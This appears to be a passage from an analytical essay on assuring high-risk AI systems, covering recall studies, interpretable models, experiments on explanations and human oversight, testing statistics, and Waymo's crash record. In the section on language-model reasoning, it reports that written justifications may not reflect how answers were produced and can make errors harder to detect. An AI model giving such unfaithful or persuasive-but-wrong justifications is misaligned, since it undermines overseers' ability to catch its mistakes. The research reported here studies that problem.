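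A later study found a weaker link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after approval. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one, but the gap shrank considerably when the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no warning reports, their model predicted a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software.

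Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults to correct. A device without recalls may be safe or may just be unmonitored. Together, the two studies moderately support requiring clinical evidence, and more strongly support monitoring new devices closely in their first two years.

### Whether the EU's rules demand too much

Some people who accept assurance in principle think the AI Act asks for too much of it. Raposo, writing in September 2026, complained that a single set of standards must serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. Few assessors are competent to apply the Act alongside the other laws that cover the same product, and start-ups may not know which procedure applies to them. Raposo argued that this uncertainty favours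 companies with enough lawyers, money and time, and that it also weakens the protection of fundamental rights, because authorities will apply unclear rules inconsistently.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch opposes the 2026 amendment, objecting in *The AI Omnibus* that legislators weakened important safeguards before they had started to apply. Critics of the Act therefore have little evidence for their case, since nobody has yet seen what the high-risk rules cost in practice or how many harms they prevent. In response to the complaint about missing standards, Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the law could work without them because providers may show compliance in other ways, and that late national enforcement is the bigger obstacle. Caroli is right about the law, but a start-up with six employees would find it expensive to prove compliance without a standard to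 follow.

Raposo's complaint is more convincing about unclear rules than about excessive ones, because most of what the Act requires, such as risk management, testing, logs and monitoring, is also part of a careful assurance process. When the law requires less, as it does for medical devices in the United States, few companies volunteer to run trials that measure what happens to patients.

### When this position would refuse a system

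The argument for deployment holds only under certain conditions, and some high-risk uses don't meet them. One is that people can measure the outcome. Breast screening has a measurable outcome, because a woman either develops cancer or doesn't. Smart Check had only officials' opinions about which applications deserved an investigation.

To compare an AI system fairly with current practice, researchers must also test both on the same kind of cases, count the same errors, and include the people who will use the system. The stethoscope's accuracy was a poor guide to what busy doctors would do with it.

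An organisation that deploys a high-risk system needs feedback about its mistakes, including those it would not normally see. A welfare office that investigates only high-scoring applicants never learns about the fraud it missed, unless it also checks a random sample of the others. A court could check its decisions to jail defendants only by randomly releasing some of those it would otherwise jail, and few judges would agree to that.

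Finally, someone must be able to withdraw the system, and this can get harder the longer it runs. In a trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted growths during colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it. But in another study, which compared results before and after such software was introduced, doctors who had become used to it found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. That is a single study, and other changes at the clinics could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that switched the software off would provide worse care than it did before buying it, at least until its doctors had practised working without it.

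## Whether explanations and human review make a risky system acceptable

Besides testing a high-risk system, organisations that deploy it usually promise that a person will review its output before anyone acts on it, with an explanation to help that person notice errors. The AI Act requires human oversight and lets people affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role. If these safeguards worked well, reviewers would catch many of the errors that tests missed, and a city could reasonably accept a less reliable model.

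### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Researchers call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to see the actual rule that leads from the facts to the result, as with a published points list. Other models are opaque, either because they are too complicated to follow or because their makers keep them secret. Developers often add a second program to describe how an opaque model reached its output, but that program only estimates the model's rule.

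An explanation of a model can be plausible and wrong. Suppose a welfare model flags everyone who has registered at three or more addresses in two years, using no other information. The city can't inspect how the model works, so it buys a program that looks for a simple rule to reproduce the flags, but the program uses only income records. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 have moved that often, and 90 of them have irregular incomes, compared with 10 of the other 900. The program therefore reports that the model flags people with irregular incomes. This rule matches the model for 980 applicants, and a fraud investigator would find it sensible. But an applicant who believes it may spend a week collecting payslips that can't change the result, instead of getting the letter she needed from the landlord who evicted her.

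The newsroom ProPublica fitted a formula to scores from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, found that the formula used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this was a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she replied that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal record are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. The scores could still be unfair if COMPAS doesn't use race, but a defendant should then contest them on different grounds.

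Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model, but they don't show how those parts influenced it. Rudin prints two heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it. If the model is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She also finds that simple models usually perform about as well as complicated ones on data that consist of meaningful facts about people, contrary to the common belief that readable models are less accurate.

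Her best example is a machine-learned model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of three descriptions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- a person of any age with more than three previous offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, a short rule that predicts arrest for some people and no arrest for everyone else had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS also requires a much longer form, which creates more opportunities for typing mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 27% chance (0.99¹³⁰) of containing no mistakes.

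Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. She doubts that the market will lead companies to build readable models, because they can't charge much for a three-line model that anyone can copy.

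The proposal is convincing for bail and welfare scores, but it would change much less for images and language. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she hopes researchers can make it more readable. Nobody has a readable model that summarises a medical file as well as a large language model does. Her rule would therefore still permit opaque models where people find them hardest to check.

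A readable model can also be wrong, and readers may not notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Amsterdam's Smart Check was also readable, but it failed its pilot.

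The strongest reason for a readable rule is that people can argue about it. A defence lawyer who reads the Florida model can ask why it makes the same prediction for a 20-year-old man with no record as for someone with four previous offences.

### Landgrebe's case for certification instead

In *Certifiable AI*, the philosopher Jobst Landgrebe (2022) proposed giving up on explaining complicated models. He argued that nobody can trace cause and effect through millions or billions of parameters, and that heatmaps and similar tools only give users a story about the model. He would have engineers treat AI as they treat passenger jets, by writing down what the system must do, testing it, and specifying the conditions under which it may operate.

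Landgrebe also wants the last steps of a critical system to follow fixed rules, which engineers can test exactly. In his example, an electricity company's chatbot uses a learned component to translate a customer's message into a logical formula. A theorem prover then works out whether the formula amounts to, say, a request to cancel a contract. Fixed rules carry out the request, and messages that match no formula go to staff.

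However, fixed rules can't correct bad input. If the learned component translates "please don't cancel my contract" as a request to cancel, the system will cancel the contract. Landgrebe acknowledges that his guarantee holds only if the translations are correct. Smart Check also applied a fixed cut-off to its scores, but that couldn't make up for the scores being unreliable.

Medical examples better support Landgrebe's main claim. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Likewise, the Swedish mammography trial could show that screening with AI was about as safe as double reading without an explanation of how the software calculated its scores. Welfare scoring has no comparable outcome to test against, so a certificate for a welfare model would mostly confirm that its scores match officials' judgments.

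Landgrebe's own paper describes a fault that ordinary testing could miss. An image classifier had learned to recognise horses from notes printed on the photographs, and researchers discovered this by inspecting heatmaps. When they moved the notes to pictures of cars, the model classified the cars as horses. The classifier would have passed any test on photographs from the same collection. Explanations can therefore help developers find a flaw that affects thousands of cases, even if they don't show a user whether a particular answer is right.

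### Experiments with clinicians

Researchers can test whether explanations protect users from a bad model by giving them one that the researchers know is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). The clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and made diagnoses. Some of the AI predictions they saw were deliberately biased, for example rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays, which could have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant features.

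Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians made 73.0% of the diagnoses correctly without AI. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmap explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Chance could easily account for that 2.2-point difference, so the heatmaps did little to protect against the biased model.

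Heatmaps add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added to the prediction, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

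### Written reasoning from language models

Large language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, and many write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. The written steps need not match the calculation that produced the answer, and the leading companies usually show users only a summary of them. Written reasoning seems more useful than a heatmap because a reader can check each step, but these two problems limit that advantage.

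The most favourable evidence comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

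Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helped doctors identify and correct its errors, but their own figures support this only weakly. Radiologists adopted 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of those that came without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75% without it. In cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although a regression that allowed for the correctness of the advice still showed a benefit. The ranked list was the most misleading format, with radiologists following its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

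People who can't check an answer themselves are in a harder position. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to very hard science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The results work out as follows:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
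|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning and the one-sided argument mostly made people agree with the answers more often. Only seeing arguments both for and against an answer made them noticeably more willing to reject wrong ones. But each condition had 25 participants, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so any of the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

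In a smaller study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Zhu and colleagues then used language models in place of human judges to compare many systems. The most accurate systems tended to produce justifications that made errors harder to detect. In one model family, training on people's preferences between answers also made errors harder to detect, perhaps because wrong answers read more fluently. Adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with other attempts at the same problem, helped, but rewording the justifications didn't.

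A reader's own opinion can also make errors harder to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning that contained deliberate errors, and those who agreed with the model's verdict noticed fewer of them. Missing steps were hardest to notice. People do look at evidence when they can get it. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both source passages for every claim, and only three opened none. A welfare office might therefore help its caseworkers more by showing them the bank record behind a flag than by adding a paragraph explaining the flag.

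### Green's criticism of human oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks legislators have largely ignored it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on oversight people mostly can't provide, and that they make flawed tools look acceptable because someone is supposedly overseeing them.

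Green's examples include a 2016 decision in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. The court required written warnings and said the score must not determine the sentence. These conditions allowed the court to accept the tool without settling whether it was good enough. In Detroit, police officers must confirm a face recognition match before they act on it, but they still arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed. The police chief blamed poor detective work. The confirmation rule had failed to protect Williams, but it let the department blame a person instead of the software.

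Reviewers can also make outcomes worse by overriding a tool. The economist Alex Albright studied judges in Kentucky in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). The state's risk tool came with a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, and judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the car's specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw them agree still followed the advice more, and those who saw them disagree didn't become more careful. Explanations raised accuracy, but mainly by making people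 agree with the system more often. When participants overrode the system, they introduced errors more than twice as often as they fixed them, though someone overriding it at random would reject three right answers for every wrong one.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern. AI predictions raised people's accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. But people who also saw a language model's explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the predicted probabilities. The differences between formats fell just short of statistical significance. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

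Human review has helped in some settings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child welfare staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than correct ones. The staff also had the details of the phone call and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

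The order of work matters too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations than with ordinary explanations, but they liked these designs less. Employers may also dislike them because they take time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a related point Green made to the Financial Times, that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

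Green would bar a public agency from adopting an algorithm until the agency has shown that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. These requirements would be expensive for small agencies, but an agency that relies on human review to make an unreliable system safe should have evidence that the review catches mistakes.

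### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and that, according to Bloomberg, the US military's targeting system, Maven, had recommended the site as a target. A newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), summarizes the Bloomberg investigation. According to that summary, officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, although the newsletter's headline mentions only AI as a cause.

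Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision.

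No official findings are public. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an officer accepted the recommendation without checking it or checked it against the same outdated images. In the second case, even a conscientious reviewer could have approved the strike.

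### Finding errors, hearing appeals and assigning responsibility

An organisation can measure whether its reviewers find errors. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and counting how many the screeners spot. A welfare office could add 50 flags it knows are wrong to a month's work, and remove them before they reach any applicant. If caseworkers reject only 10 of the 50, their review catches about a fifth of such errors, and the office shouldn't count on it to make up for a poor model. Giving caseworkers independent records and having them form an opinion before they see the model's score would probably help them catch more errors than a longer explanation would.

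To appeal, an applicant has to know which facts actually caused the system to flag her. A readable model can show her those facts, but a program that only estimates why an opaque model flagged her may send her looking for the wrong documents. She also needs someone with the time and authority to reverse the decision. Appeals can correct individual mistakes even when reviewers are poor at finding them, but only for people who know that a mistake has happened and are able to complain.

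People who claim a right to a human decision want a person involved even if that person doesn't improve the results, partly because somebody should answer for the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that the nearest employee can become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. A caseworker with 200 flags to clear in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She can sign a form in that time, but she can't read three months of bank statements, so the manager who set the quota is more responsible for a wrongly approved flag than the caseworker is.

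## What testing can prove about rare failures

If human reviewers miss many of a system's errors, organisations depend more on tests to show that errors are rare. Tests measure common errors well. If an error affects one scan in 50, a hospital that runs diagnostic software on 10,000 old scans will see it about 200 times. But if an error affects one scan in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the hospital won't see it at all. A screening programme that used the software to read a million scans a year would make that error about ten times.

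### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the program fails once in 1,000 trials, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

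For any other limit, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The 95% means that a program whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the program is good enough. If every program a tester receives fails exactly once in 1,000 trials, about one in 20 will still pass.

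*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *p* is 0.0000000109 per mile and 3/*p* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths to occur.

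A car also has to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing. A car exactly as safe as they are would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have a 5% chance of having none. A car twice as safe passes 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe passes 74% of the time. If one person dies during the test, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

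This creates a problem for people who would refuse a system until its makers prove it safe. A company cannot drive 275 million miles on public roads without first putting its cars there. A safety driver protects people during the test, but the results then reflect the car and the driver together. Simulated miles are cheap and harm nobody, but they include only situations that engineers thought of or recorded.

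### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. The usual target for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. By the rule of three, proving that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

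In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot feasibly measure the level of reliability such software needs. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours, and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But experiments had shown that different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. That takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

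The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then *t*/(*t* + *s*). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another year without failing, and about a 9% chance of running for another ten.

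None of them concluded that such software is unsafe. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but regulators could confirm it only after the planes had flown for a very long time. They had approved the planes based on careful design, inspection and engineering experience, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that evidence into a failure rate of one in a billion.

### What the arithmetic assumes

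Trials without failures are informative only if test conditions match those in use. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, operates in cities that get almost no snow, so we can't tell from its record there how its cars would handle an icy hill in Boston. Even among the cities it already serves, one city's record is a limited guide. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas to calculate how much an insurer should rely on a city's own record. That record got between 12% and 46% of the weight in the estimate, depending on the city, and the pooled data got the rest.

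The software also has to stay the same throughout the test, but driverless cars get new releases all the time. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. If Waymo restarted the count with each release, it would probably never finish. It therefore adds the miles from all releases together, which shows how its cars have performed overall but not how the latest version will perform.

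Trials must also be independent. Human drivers make mistakes one at a time, but every car in a fleet runs the same program. If that program can't cope with a city-wide power cut, hundreds of cars may fail within minutes after years without trouble. Similarly, 300 cars that cross the same junction on the same sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated trips.

Finally, testers must recognise failures and record what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, and a log that only counts failures does not distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors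 try to use them cautiously. It is also hard to tell whether braking was necessary when the monitor brakes and no crash follows. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on how they model other drivers' behaviour.

Some companies and journalists have used a quicker measure, how often a safety driver has to take over. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue against basing safety claims on trends in this rate. Drivers who come to trust a car may intervene less often, including when they should, and a company can improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

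### Shortening the test with earlier evidence

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian methods use what engineers knew before the test began. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different failure rates, and updates it as results come in. But with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify an exact shape.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least confidence in the car.

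When nobody dies during the test, the worst prior contains just two possibilities. With probability *q*, the car only just meets its goal, a death rate of *g* per mile. Otherwise it is only just worse than *p*, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Each mile without a death slightly favours the better car. After *n* miles, the odds in its favour are approximately

*q*/(1 − *q*) × e^((*p* − *g*)*n*).

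For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1, so the distance needed is

*n* = ln(19 × (1 − *q*)/*q*) ÷ (*p* − *g*).

If *p* is the human death rate and *g* is a hundredth of it, the results are as follows:

| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence therefore cuts the test to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while weak evidence makes it much longer. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road test. The method makes the assessor's reasoning consistent, but it can't establish whether the starting confidence was justified.

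Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for that confidence. A car can have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Assessors can then check what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. Simulation without failures adds some support. But a backup system helps only with dangers that it detects, and there are very few earlier driverless fleets to learn from. A claim of 90% confidence that a new car is 100 times safer than human drivers would need much better support than its designers' opinion.

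A single death would also make the shorter test much longer. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. With that limit and 90% starting confidence, their theorem implies that one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, in the worst case that the assessor's statement allows, a good car would be nearly perfect, so a death would be very strong evidence that the car isn't a good one.

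### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to test some of these ideas. The most useful independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excludes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. The IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the cars' mileage, because no national rule requires companies to publish these figures, and other companies don't publish theirs.

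Deciding which crashes to count was difficult because companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas people don't report around half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car hadn't carried expensive sensors and a company's name. Across all companies, including trips with a safety driver, 159 of 736 crashes possibly met that standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

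| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The Austin figure is very uncertain because two crashes in about half a million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 13 per million miles. The gap in San Francisco was 35%, much smaller than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. This comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because the human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city.

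Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They had three collisions with cyclists, when human drivers would have had about 2.5 over the same distance, which is too few to tell whether Waymo's cars were better or worse.

Teoh and colleagues note that a car isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers do. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Replacing average drivers with such cars will reduce a city's crashes, but someone who always drives sober and attentively gains less by taking a driverless taxi. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

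Waymo's own analysis, which it publishes online, covers more miles. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In Austin, where they had driven 21 million miles by then, they had 84% fewer injury crashes.

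The company and the institute disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles and the institute puts it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for the busy streets where its taxis mostly drive and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make a large difference. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in the city, while the institute's injury figures imply 76%. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the institute's 1.27 would give only 47%, although the two count injuries differently. The cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in all these comparisons, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human baseline.

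Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because about half of the driverless Waymo cars in the institute's sample had nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that somebody was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, and that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars can't explain the whole advantage, because having nobody inside doesn't affect how often a car crashes. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent.

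### What 50 million miles can settle

The institute's data answer one question convincingly and leave another open. If Waymo's cars had been exactly as safe as human drivers, the numbers over the same 50 million miles would have looked like this:

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Chance of a count this low if the cars were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes worth reporting to the police | 203 | 64 | Less than one in a billion |
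| Crashes with a known injury | 74 | 14 | Less than one in a billion |
| Involvements in a fatal crash | 1.1 | 0 | 33% |

Luck can't explain the first two results, though the comparison may have other flaws. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes. The last row counts vehicles, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 0.55, and the chance of seeing none is 58%.

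By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles. That total would pass Kalra and Paddock's test only if nobody had died in a crash involving the cars, and the miles would still come from many versions of the software. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths alone, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since speeding and drunk driving cause both and the cars do neither. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence, though Waymo produced it. It would be misleading if the software had a fault that rarely caused a crash but usually killed someone when it did. Uber's and Cruise's earlier driverless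 programmes each ended after a single terrible crash. Cruise never published its mileage in a form that let the institute calculate a crash rate, so Waymo's good results don't show that another company's cars are safe.

### The school-bus fault

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for these buses but then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

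NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation for the recall. Its cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way if they are blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Two features that had each worked acceptably before the release therefore produced a dangerous result together.

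The first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus, near children who were getting off. The agency reasoned that with so many miles driven, similar incidents had probably happened already. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles, and in December it formally recalled the software. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

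Crash statistics would not have revealed the school-bus fault. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles between the software's wide release in mid-September and the start of the fix. Waymo's average rate implies about nine injury crashes over that distance. The fault caused none of them, so the average could have kept improving until a car hit a child.

People who watched the buses found the problem much sooner. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, one of them just after a student had crossed in front of the car. According to The Robot Report, the district complained that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured it that a software update would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official then asked whether Waymo had complied and whether it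 had developed an adequate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

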